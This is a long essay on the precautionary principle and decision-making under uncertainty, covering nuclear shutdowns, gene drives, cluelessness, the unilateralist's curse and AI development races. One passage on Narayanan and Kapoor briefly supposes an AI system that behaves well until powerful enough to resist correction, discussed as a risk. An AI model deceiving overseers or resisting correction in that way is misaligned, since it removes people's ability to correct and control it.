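The philosopher Hans Jonas gave a well-known argument for caution in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). When people disagree about what a powerful technology will do, he thought, they should give more weight to the prediction of disaster than to the prediction of benefit. His main reasons were these:

- Evolution takes small steps and can afford many mistakes. Modern technology takes large steps quickly, so one mistake may be too big to correct.
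- Technologies gather momentum. People are free to choose the first step, but they have much less choice about the later ones.
- People may gamble with what is theirs, but no generation owns humanity's future, so none may stake it.
- Humanity can live without the greatest possible good, but not with the greatest possible evil.

Jonas made an exception for a leader who risks everything to save a nation from destruction, but not for one who does so to improve a life that is already tolerable.

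Jonas's rule works well when the present is tolerable and a proposed improvement is dangerous. It helps less when both predictions are bad. Some scientists want to study cooling the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere, because they fear disastrous warming. Their critics fear disaster from the spraying, so both sides could cite the rule. People also need some way to decide which predictions to take seriously, since anyone can invent a disaster.

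### Taleb's case for a narrow rule

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) recommends a strict rule only for harms that are both systemic and ruinous. A systemic harm spreads through a whole system, such as the world's food supply. A ruinous harm allows no recovery. The rule would forbid any action that risks such harm unless scientists were nearly certain that it was safe. For everything else, the paper recommends ordinary risk management, weighing costs against benefits.

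Part of their reasoning is that small risks of ruin add up if people keep taking them. They also argue that permanent harm is an infinite loss. Any probability of it above zero therefore gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

The argument from infinity can also be used against a ban, which might have its own tiny chance of ending in ruin, for instance by depriving people of a vaccine they will need in a terrible pandemic. If so, both options have an infinite expected loss, and the calculation can't rank them. People could choose the option with the smaller chance of ruin, but they would then have to compare probabilities, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

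The paper also has a more useful idea, which does not depend on infinity. Taleb and his co-authors think that people can often tell whether a harm could spread everywhere by looking at how the parts of the system are connected, even without knowing what the harm would be. A gas that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks down will travel around the world, whatever its effects. This test could have singled out CFCs in 1930, before any chemist had connected them with ozone.

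The test would also flag many things that turn out well. English colonists shipped honeybees to Virginia in the 1620s, and swarms then spread across much of North America by themselves. Nobody could have recalled them, but American farmers now depend on honeybees to pollinate their crops.

### Nuclear power and modified crops

Taleb and colleagues would apply the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear power used in small quantities. They accept that a reactor accident can do great harm, but scientists have studied the risks closely and the damage would be far from global. Governments can therefore weigh nuclear power's risks against its benefits, as long as they keep its use small. Quantity matters because harm often grows faster than the dose. For example, a fall from ten metres injures a person more than ten times as badly as a fall from one metre.

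They argue that genetically modified crops are dangerous even in small quantities, because plants reproduce and can breed with wild relatives. Many people also eat the same few crops. In 2014, modified varieties made up almost 90% of the corn and 94% of the soybeans grown in the United States.

The verdict on nuclear power is mostly convincing. Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident, spread fallout over much of Europe but did not threaten humanity. However, the verdict leaves out that a civilian nuclear programme can help a country acquire nuclear weapons, which is a more plausible route to worldwide disaster than a reactor accident.

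The paper's case against genetically modified crops is weaker. Modified plants do escape from fields. In 2010, researchers found modified canola growing along roadsides across North Dakota. But a gene can spread widely without ruining anything, so the argument also needs a plausible way for the spread to cause a collapse. The paper points to the danger of planting one variety over huge areas, but its example is the nineteenth-century potato famine, and those potatoes were not genetically modified.

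Taleb and his co-authors reply that traditional breeding works slowly, so harmful varieties die out locally before they can spread. That is true of much of farming history but not of all modern breeding. Since the 1920s, breeders have also exposed seeds and buds to radiation, which changes many genes at random, and then selected the useful results. The Rio Red grapefruit came from irradiated buds. If a crop is safe because of its long evolutionary record, these varieties should worry people too.

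In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies found no conclusive evidence that genetically engineered crops had caused environmental problems, though it said that long-term changes were hard to assess. As the paper rightly argues, a few decades without evident harm can't rule out a rare, irreversible disaster. But the same is true of the irradiated crops, so this argument can't justify treating engineered and irradiated crops differently.

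### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that strong versions of the principle lead "in no direction at all". Such a version might forbid any step that could cause serious harm until somebody proves it safe. But banning a technology and doing nothing are also steps, and either may cause serious harm. The rule would therefore forbid a regulator both from approving a new medicine, which may expose patients to side effects, and from refusing it, which may leave others to die of the disease.

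Sunstein thinks people miss this because they look at only some of the risks. A new danger is usually more vivid than one people are used to.

Sachs replies in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that the principle neither ignores trade-offs nor demands the removal of all risk. He argues that it is valuable because it makes companies study the dangers of their products before anyone is hurt. American drug law works this way. In 1960 Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve thalidomide because the company's evidence of safety was inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, nearly all of them in other countries.

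Drug law avoids the paralysis that Sunstein describes by requiring the company to prove that its drug is safe without requiring the regulator to prove that refusing it is safe. Such a rule gives clear advice, but it can also do great damage if nobody counts the harm from refusal.

### What Japan's nuclear shutdown cost

Within 14 months of the Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011, Japan had stopped all its reactors. Power companies burned more imported fossil fuel, and electricity became more expensive. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated how many people died because higher prices led them to use less heating.

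The study compared regions that had relied on nuclear power to different degrees. The Tokyo region had got 28% of its electricity from nuclear power, and its prices rose by 38% between January 2011 and December 2014. The Chugoku region had got only 3%, and its prices rose by 15%. The government had to approve price changes, which depended on the companies' costs, so a local rise in demand could not explain the difference.

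The three economists combined these prices with monthly deaths and hourly temperatures in Japan's 21 largest cities from 2007 to 2014. They adjusted for each city's usual seasonal pattern and for nationwide events. Cold weather killed more people when electricity cost more, but the effect was clear only below freezing. Prices had no clear effect on deaths in hot weather.

They put the toll at about 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities from 2011 to 2014. These cities had 28% of Japan's population, so the national figure would be over 4,500 if people elsewhere reacted the same way and had similar weather. By comparison, local authorities attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation around Fukushima, and one projection put the eventual deaths from radiation at 130.

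That comparison does not settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, because closing other reactors could only save people from future accidents. To save 4,500 lives in four years, the shutdown would have had to prevent more than three accidents as deadly as Fukushima, which is very unlikely. The evacuation, also a precaution, caused most of the deaths from the Fukushima accident. Neidell and colleagues left the comparison out of the abstract when they revised the paper as *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021).

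The government also asked people to save electricity, for example by setting air conditioners no lower than 28°C. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compares regions with different saving targets and estimates that these campaigns could have caused nearly 7,710 early deaths a year, especially in hot weather. It attributes only 10 to 30% of the fall in electricity use to higher prices. Many of these deaths therefore came from the way Japan handled the shortage. Japan might have lost far fewer lives if it had closed its reactors but urged old people to keep their air conditioning on.

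Germany also closed reactors after Fukushima. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* describes a study in which economists put the benefits of the closures at up to $2 billion a year, mostly from avoided accidents and nuclear waste, and the costs at $12.2 billion.

All these studies are evidence against closing reactors as a precaution, but not against Taleb's narrower rule, which leaves limited use of nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

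### Repairs by Gardiner, Steel and Sunstein

One way to make a precautionary rule precise is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which decision theorists call maximin. As a general rule, it is far too cautious. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that someone following it would have to turn down a much better job in another city because the plane might crash on the way.

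In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using maximin only when four conditions hold. He took the first three from John Rawls:

- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees.
- The other options could have outcomes that they cannot accept.
- All the outcomes they consider are realistic.

The case of Harsanyi's traveller doesn't meet the first two conditions, because the chance of a crash is known and the better job matters a lot. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster explains that the last condition keeps the principle from requiring precautions against every disaster someone can imagine. The same condition also makes the principle less useful when people don't know which harms are possible. Nobody in 1930 could have listed damage to the ozone layer as a realistic outcome, so nobody could have used Gardiner's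 principle against CFCs.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single rule captures what people mean by precaution, and suggests that a collection of practices from navigation matches their intuitions better. That may be true of how people use the word, but a regulator still needs to know which practice to follow.

The philosopher Daniel Steel accepts that the principle can take many forms, and in a 2015 book he set two requirements for using any of them. The first, consistency, directly addresses Sunstein's objection by requiring that the version used to justify a precaution not also count against it. The second, efficiency, requires people to choose the less costly of the precautions that meet the first requirement. Steel calls the two together proportionality.

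Sunstein has also proposed replacements for the principle. For irreversible harms, people should be willing to pay extra to keep their options open, as in Arrow and Fisher's account of quasi-option value. For catastrophic harms, they should take even unlikely disasters seriously, and in some cases act to prevent the worst one when they can't estimate probabilities. He adds that they must consider the cost of the precaution and any catastrophe it might cause.

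### Should scientists release a gene drive against malaria?

A gene drive is a piece of DNA that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of the usual half. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London reported a drive that wiped out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes within 7 to 11 generations by making females infertile. The World Health Organization estimates that malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young children in Africa.

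A drive can spread from a small release. If it passed to every offspring and did not affect breeding, and it started at 1% of the gene copies in a population, its share after n generations would be

1 − 0.99^(2^n)

That is about 47% after six generations and 92% after eight. The real drive would spread more slowly because it affects breeding, but it could still be very hard to recall.

The rules give different advice about a release:

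| Rule | Advice |
|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Do not use uncertainty as an excuse to skip affordable safeguards. No verdict on the release itself. |
| Wingspread Statement | The researchers must supply the evidence, and the people affected must take part. Compare the drive with nets, vaccines and no action. |
| Proof of safety first | No release, because no cage can show everything that will happen in the wild. |
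| Jonas | Heed the worse forecast, though another decade of malaria is a bad forecast too. |
| Taleb and colleagues | Probably no release, because the drive spreads by itself. |
| Gardiner | No verdict while so many people die of malaria. |
| Steel | Neither a ban nor an unlimited release. Look for something in between. |
| Sunstein | Pay for a way to stop the drive, if the price in lives is not too high. |

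Gardiner's principle does not apply because its second condition fails. Without the drive, people can be sure only of an outcome in which malaria keeps killing children, so they have a great deal to gain from using it. If vaccines and bed nets cut deaths to a few thousand a year, the condition might hold, and the principle could then support forgoing the drive.

To apply Steel's requirement, suppose a plausible route to serious and irreversible harm is enough to justify a precaution. This standard counts against an unlimited release of the gene drive, because the drive might spread to related species or remove an insect that other animals eat. It also counts against a ban, because malaria kills people. A drive that dies out after several generations, tested first on an island, might pass. Someone could still defend the ban by counting only ecological harm, so the result depends on who decides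 which harms count.

Sunstein's approach requires numerical estimates. If the drive would prevent a quarter of malaria deaths, each year of delay would mean about 150,000 more deaths. If a year of study would reduce the chance of an ecological catastrophe by one in 1,000, waiting would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe were at least as bad as 150 million deaths. A reduction of one in 100 would lower that figure to 15 million.

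The versions of the precautionary principle that give the clearest verdicts on gene drives do so by leaving out the harm malaria causes. Versions that include this harm require the estimates that many supporters of precaution hoped to avoid, but they still give some useful advice. They count against both an immediate release everywhere and a permanent ban, and they give researchers a reason to develop a gene drive that stops spreading by itself.

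### Resilience as an alternative

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies rely too much on anticipation, the effort to prevent particular dangers in advance. He preferred resilience, the ability to cope with harm after it appears and to learn from it. He argued that people who demand proof of safety before any trial miss the chance to learn from errors. They may also end up less safe, because the same activity often brings both danger and protection. Jogging, for example, raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it over a lifetime.

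Wildavsky also thought that wealth makes people safer, and that rules that slow economic growth therefore cause deaths. In 2010, an earthquake in Chile killed about 500 people, while one in Haiti, a much poorer country, killed at least 100,000, even though the Chilean earthquake released about 500 times as much energy. Wealth was not the only difference. The Haitian earthquake struck much closer to a large city, and Chile had strict building codes, which are a form of anticipation. Wildavsky accepted that anticipation works when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it.

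Other writers reverse the burden of proof. The philosopher Max More's "proactionary principle" protects the freedom to innovate and requires anyone who wants a restriction to justify it, taking into account the benefits people would lose. Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) defends a similar default, with an exception for harms that are likely, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. CFCs would not have qualified for that exception in 1930, or even in 1974, because the damage was slow. Requiring harm to be immediate and likely excludes most unforeseen dangers.

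The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply resilience to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They doubt that anyone can identify AI's risks well enough before deployment for precaution to work. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which protects people from terrorists whether or not they use AI.

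They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because everyone would then depend on the same few models. One leak or hidden flaw could defeat the whole policy. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) adds that precautionary limits need a stronger justification than other rules because they restrict people before there is clear evidence of harm. It argues that the case for a limit is even weaker if a less restrictive policy could deal with the same risk.

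Much of this advice is good whatever one thinks about the risk of extinction. Better DNA screening and stronger computer security would help against known dangers and some unknown ones, and neither requires predicting which attacker or model will cause the trouble.

### When resilience fails

Resilience depends on people being able to repair the damage. In January 2003 a computer worm called Slammer doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds and reached most of its targets within ten minutes, too fast for anyone to respond. But owners could remove the worm by restarting their machines and install a patch Microsoft had released six months earlier. If the worm had permanently destroyed the machines, its speed would have been disastrous.

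Slow harms can also defeat resilience if they continue after people discover them, as the damage from CFCs did. Extinction defeats it completely.

A society may also fail to build the defences it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government has done little to make the country more resilient to AI risks, because this requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. They also accept that restricting access to advanced AI may help in the short run, and that pre-release testing could give defenders more time to prepare. Their approach is meant to replace precaution, but it may still need some.

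Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with people who fear superintelligence mainly about whether AI failures will start small. They argue that a system that misreads instructions would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that its owners would shut it down and redesign it. This is plausible for ordinary mistakes, but early failures would not protect people from a system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction. Narayanan and Kapoor regard detecting such deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help solve it.

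They acknowledge that some of their proposals, including releasing open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these proposals cautiously and being ready to change course. But a government that changed its mind could stop only future releases.

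## If the long-run effects are unknown, is caution better founded than haste?

The argument for caution starts from people's ignorance of a new technology's long-run effects, but they know just as little about the long-run effects of delaying it. If neither can be foreseen, ignorance seems to give no more reason to wait than to go ahead. Philosophers call it cluelessness when people lack sufficient grounds for judging which of two actions has the better consequences overall.

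### Lenman's bandit

James Lenman set out the problem in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagines a bandit in ancient times who destroys a village in what is now southern Germany but spares a pregnant woman out of pity. She turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Andreas Mogensen retells a real story of this kind in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019). A priest named Johann Kühberger reportedly told a colleague that as a boy he had saved the young Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

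Much smaller acts can have effects just as large. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and they delay others in turn. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born, who changes other people's lives in the same way.

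MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* sets out Lenman's argument against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. The Holocaust changed who was born in every later generation, so a consequentialist could hardly know whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it. Since everyone knows that he did, Lenman concludes that consequentialism must be false.

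Rejecting consequentialism does not solve the problem for a government deciding about a technology because, as Greaves points out, any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. It also doesn't help much to say that the bandit is not to blame for what Hitler freely chose to do because, according to the notes, the reasons for relieving a famine don't seem to depend on whether a drought or a corrupt government caused it.

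### When unknown effects cancel out

Greaves argues that the effects of an act don't fade with time, because the number of people whose existence depends on it grows with each generation. The good and bad effects will only partly cancel. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will be about 8 units from zero on average after 100 effects, and about 80 after 10,000.

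Greaves answers that people should compare the effects they can reasonably expect, because they can't know the actual ones. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking past her, and nothing makes one more likely than the other. These possibilities therefore add nothing to the difference in expected value between the two acts, however large the actual effects turn out to be. The remaining difference is the foreseeable benefit of getting her safely across.

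This answer relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should treat two possibilities as equally likely when their evidence favours neither. Lenman rejects the principle, which can produce contradictions. Suppose somebody is about to take a book from an unseen shelf. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the chance of red is one half, but if they are ten colours including red, it is one tenth. Greaves replies that these contradictions show only that the principle has limits. It still gives the right answer for a coin about which people know nothing, and doctors rely on similar reasoning when they interpret medical trials.

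She calls cases like the old lady's "simple." If she is right about them, the fact that a pause or a launch would change who is born is not an objection to either.

### Why slowing a technology is a complex case

In what Greaves calls complex cases, people have specific reasons to expect one option to have better long-run effects, different specific reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which may increase the population, though parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. A larger population could damage the environment or speed up invention. These arguments are not symmetrical, so people can't assume that they cancel out.

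*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. The dispute matters less for technology policy, where complex cases are common anyway.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to slow a powerful new technology by ten years. Engineers would have more time to find faults, so there should be fewer accidents. But cures that depend on the technology would come later, and some patients would die waiting. Different people would also be in charge when it arrived. They might be more careful because regulators had ten years to prepare, or more reckless because the companies and countries most willing to ignore the slowdown had moved ahead.

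The government has some evidence about the accidents a technology could cause, the cures it could bring, and how a delay could shift power, but it can't measure all three on one scale. Engineers know something about accidents and doctors know something about cures, but nobody has good statistics on who gains power when a technology arrives late.

### Crucial considerations

A single further point can reverse the conclusion. Bostrom calls such a point a "crucial consideration", an idea or argument that would change the direction people should take, not just the details of the plan.

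One of Bostrom's examples, in *Superintelligence* (2014), is about the order in which technologies arrive. Delaying superintelligence would give researchers longer to learn how to control it, but another dangerous technology, such as very advanced nanotechnology, might arrive in the meantime. A superintelligence that people could control might protect them from nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would not help against superintelligence.

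Suppose superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology 10%. If superintelligence comes first, and a safe one removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 20%. If a delay lets nanotechnology come first, people face both dangers, and even cutting the risk from superintelligence to 15% would leave a total of 23.5%. The delay would reduce the total only if it cut the risk from superintelligence below about 11%.

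Another consideration could reverse the conclusion again. For example, countries that had learned to control nanotechnology together might handle superintelligence much better. So people who have found one crucial consideration have some reason to suspect they have missed others.

### Options that nobody can rank

One response to complex cases is to use a range of probabilities in place of a single figure. The table does this for the ten-year slowdown, with invented numbers. An accident would cost 100, reckless leadership would cost 50, and later cures would cost 10. The government's evidence fits three sets of probabilities equally well:

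| Set | Cut in the chance of an accident | Rise in the chance of reckless leadership | Net value of slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 10 points | +15 |
| 2 | 20 points | 15 points | +2.5 |
| 3 | 10 points | 25 points | −12.5 |

Under a rule called maximality, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every admissible set. Slowing has the higher expected value on the first two sets and the lower on the third, so neither option is better and the government may choose either.

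That is different from a tie, because any small bonus would decide between two exactly equal options. If slowing also protected some jobs, worth 5, its value would be 20, 7.5 or −7.5, and the options would still be unranked.

Mogensen applies maximality to charity. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant a seriously ill child's wish, while a charity that gives out bed nets could save a child's life for roughly $4,500. The nets look far better until one counts their indirect effects, including any tiny change in the chance of human extinction. He argues that the evidence about those effects is so poor that at least one reasonable set of probabilities favours Make-A-Wish. Someone who cares only about doing the most good would then be free to choose either charity.

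He admits that his argument depends on intuition at that step, because nobody has a method for working out how wide the range of probabilities should be. He also doesn't insist that maximality is correct. He is inclined to believe the usual view that the nets are better, but doesn't know how to defend it without understating the uncertainty.

Maximality also has an odd consequence, which the philosopher Adam Elga pointed out. Suppose the chance of rain could be anything from 10% to 80%. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and another pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Maximality allows a person to refuse each bet when it is offered, though taking both guarantees a gain of $5. This is a practical reason to judge policies together, since a slowdown and extra money for medical research might be clearly worthwhile as a pair even if neither is on its own.

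Settling on one best estimate instead of a range, as some people think a rational person should, produces a decision but doesn't make it any better founded, because the result depends on how the three sets are weighted. Equal weights would favour slowing by about 1.7, while giving the third set 60% of the weight and the others 20% each would favour going ahead by 4.

Greaves doubts whether the problem should trouble people as much as it does. Choosing a career, having children and going to war all raise the same problem, and most people accept that they must use their judgement in these cases. This is a good reason not to be paralysed, but it supports going ahead as much as slowing down.

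### Possibilities nobody has conceived of

The table lists only effects that someone has thought of. In a 2025 series of essays, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that people are unaware of many possible outcomes and have only a vague idea of many others. He concluded that they often have no grounds for ranking their options by overall consequences.

Even a small chance of an unlisted effect can outweigh everything else. If there is a 10% chance of one worth anything from −200 to +200, the value of slowing could be anywhere from −32.5 to +35.

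A defender of caution can reply that going ahead is more likely to produce a nasty surprise. A new technology adds something the world has never contained, while people have long experience of living without it. This difference is real but modest, because the rest of the world would keep changing during a delay and some surprises, such as iodised salt, are good.

Delay can also have unexpected effects. If governments had banned CFCs in 1930, companies might have turned to the bromine compounds that Crutzen thought would have done far more damage. Nobody at the time could have foreseen that possibility.

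### Keeping options open

People may not need to know a technology's long-run effects to want to leave later generations a choice. Those generations can decide better if they know more and the choice is still open. This argument extends quasi-option value, the value of keeping options open until more is known, to cases where people can't say what they expect to learn.

Suppose the government in the example allows the technology but requires a system for recalling it. The system costs 2 and prevents half as many accidents as slowing would. Its net gain over going ahead without it is 13, 8 or 3 on the three sets of probabilities, so maximality now rules out going ahead with no means of recall. Recall and slowing remain unranked, because slowing is better on the first set and recall is better on the other two.

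This is the most useful reply to cluelessness because it can rule out a bad option without settling the whole question. But it counts only the listed effects, and the list might leave out, for example, the possibility that whoever controlled the recall system would use it to threaten people who depended on the technology.

Delay can also close options. In 1955 the World Health Organization began a campaign to eradicate malaria, relying heavily on the insecticide DDT. It hurried partly because mosquitoes were becoming resistant to DDT, so waiting would have lost the chance. The campaign wiped out malaria in some countries but failed worldwide, and the organisation gave up the goal in 1969.

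Saving resources until people know more is also risky. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* points out that anyone who keeps accumulating resources may become a target for groups with military or political power. More options are not always better, either. A published recipe for a deadly virus gives future people another option, but most of them would be safer without it.

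The aim of keeping options open favours a slowdown only if the choices the slowdown preserves are worth more than those it destroys. This is often plausible when a release would be permanent and the slowdown is short, but much less so when waiting would hand control of the technology to someone who would never give it up.

### Relying on the near effects

People could also set the distant future aside and go by effects that are close and well evidenced. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, the philosopher Alan Hájek considers an appeal to short-term consequences as one of three ways to rescue the kind of consequentialism that Lenman attacked. According to the notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, near effects should be taken seriously because saving someone matters just as much when the act may also affect many other people in ways nobody can foresee.

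This works well for simple cases, where the distant effects give no reason to prefer either option. It would also have given the right answer about leaded petrol, since workers were dying within two years of its launch.

A rule that counts only near effects would have wrongly approved CFCs, because in 1930 all the well-evidenced effects were in their favour. It will approve any technology whose benefits come quickly and whose harms come late, which is the kind of technology the argument for caution is about.

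### Is extinction a special case?

Extinction may seem to be an exception to this uncertainty. It ends all later learning and correction, so people who know nothing else about the future might still agree that avoiding it is good.

David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, doubts that this removes cluelessness. He identifies three factors that earlier calculations left out, each of which greatly reduces the value of preventing extinction. He argues that since researchers missed these three, they have probably missed others.

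One of the three is background risk. If humanity faces a constant risk r of extinction each century, then a generation that survives its own century can expect on average

(1 − r)/r

more centuries. That is 99 centuries if the risk is 1%, but only 4 if it is 20%. Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives assumes a billion people at a time for a billion years. With a 20% risk each century, the expected number falls to about 4 billion.

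The more dangerous we expect the world to remain, the less future we can expect to gain by surviving any one danger. This reverses the usual argument that high risk makes prevention more important. The usual argument still works if the danger is high now but will soon fall and stay low. Thorstad considers that prediction a striking claim that needs more support than it gets.

His calculation reduces the number of future lives at stake, but the deaths of the eight billion people now alive would be reason enough to avoid extinction. It is harder to know which policy would avoid it. Mogensen thinks people lack good evidence that efforts to improve the far future work, and Bostrom's nanotechnology example shows how a delay could increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

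Survival also doesn't guarantee a good future. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a world in which terrorists could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase control over citizens, making the future 5% less valuable at all times.

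Suppose the future without that government is worth 100 if humanity avoids catastrophe. The 1% risk lowers its expected value to 99. With the government, the future is worth 95. Someone who cared only about preventing existential catastrophe would choose the government and leave humanity worse off in expectation. The government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%.

The result depends on the loss being permanent. If citizens could abolish the government once better defences existed, they would give up only a few decades of freedom for the same protection. The paper therefore recommends postponing irreversible decisions, for example with a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and requiring governments to renew major treaties explicitly. A worldwide pause on a dangerous technology might need an authority almost as powerful as the government in the example,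 and people might never be able to remove it.

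## How do people who want to prevent a disaster help to bring it about?

A dangerous technology stays unused only as long as everyone who could use it decides not to. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, which affects the whole world.

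### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of several well-meaning actors can take an action alone, the most optimistic one decides whether it happens. Harmful actions therefore happen too often, even if the group's average opinion is correct. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose an action is truly worth −1. Each actor's estimate of its value has a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each acts if the estimate is positive. A single actor makes this mistake with probability p = 16%. If N actors judge independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is

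1 − (1 − p)^N

| Number of actors | Chance that at least one acts | Chance that a majority favours acting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 10 | 82% | 0.2% |

In 1859 many landowners in Australia could have imported wild rabbits. One of them, Thomas Austin, brought in a dozen or two, expecting them to do little harm and provide some hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

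The figures in the table assume that the actors' errors are independent. If ten companies all relied on the same report, they would all make the same error, and the chance that any of them acted would still be 16%. Real groups are usually somewhere in between.

The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block an action. If an action is truly worth +1 and needs all five actors to agree, there is a 58% chance that at least one will refuse.

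### Should people defer to the group?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who want to serve the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They suggest three ways to do this.

People can first share their evidence and reasoning, which may end the disagreement. This doesn't work if the information is itself dangerous, such as the recipe for a deadly virus.

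They can also allow for the curse privately. Each actor asks what the action would be worth if everyone else had a lower opinion of it, much as a sensible bidder allows for the chance that the winner has overpaid. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally common, two actors should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four actors only if it is above 1. With four actors, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that someone takes an action worth −1 from 50% to 9%, but it also cuts the chance that someone takes a good action worth 0.5 from 99% to 77%.

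People can also keep their own opinion but let the group decide, by obeying the law or holding a majority vote. If they can't communicate, they can imagine how a vote would go and follow the result. National laws are little help between countries, because the country that most favours an action is the most likely to allow it. A vote among only those able to act may be biased, because it leaves out people who thought the technology too dangerous to develop.

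The main objection is that the group may be wrong. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues accept that mavericks have often brought progress, but reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They add that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders.

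*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that loyalty, habit and fear of punishment already hold people back too much, and that a rule in favour of conformity would make this worse. This is a good argument about ideas, because other astronomers could have corrected Galileo if he had been wrong. It is much weaker for a virus or a gene drive that nobody can recall. One reader suggested the sensible compromise of thinking independently but acting together.

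### "Someone less careful will build it anyway"

The model assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it. Many people who fear AI but build it disagree. They think it matters a great deal who builds it first, and their argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build the technology whether or not we do.
2. That developer would be less careful than we would.
3. Our joining in will not make the others hurry so much that the danger increases.
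4. We will stay careful even when it costs us our lead.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised before the war that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb, but at first he told nobody. When war broke out in 1939, he feared that Germany would build one, so he told colleagues in Britain and later joined the Manhattan Project. Germany never came close to having a bomb. Rotblat left the project in late 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the work continued after Germany surrendered.

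The first premise is stronger for AI, because many rich companies and several governments are known to be working on it. But a technology that is coming anyway may still arrive later if fewer people work on it, and the extra years could make it safer.

Every competitor can easily believe the second premise, but if three companies each think they are the most careful, at least two are wrong.

A careful developer that joins a race to make it safer can raise the overall risk if its entry makes everyone hurry. Suppose a careless developer with no rival would create a 20% risk of catastrophe. A careful one would create a 10% risk and, if it joined, would have an even chance of finishing first. If nobody hurried, its joining would lower the overall risk to 15%. But if competition raised both developers' risks by half, to 30% and 15%, the overall risk would be 22.5%, which is higher than if the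 careful developer had stayed out. In this example, joining lowers the overall risk only if competition raises both developers' risks by less than a third.

The fourth premise is doubtful because testing takes time. The 2015 Slate Star Codex essay *Should AI Be Open?* describes a hypothetical race between Dr Good, who tests his AI until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr Amoral, who doesn't bother. Dr Good can keep up only if he has better researchers or more money, or if he also cuts back on testing.

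### Why the founders started their companies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A year later, Legg called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century", according to Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has called AGI by far the biggest risk of the century, was an early investor in DeepMind. The founders were motivated partly by safety, but they also hoped that AI would solve scientific problems.

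In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote in an email to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman and Musk announced OpenAI that December, and the email later became public in a lawsuit.
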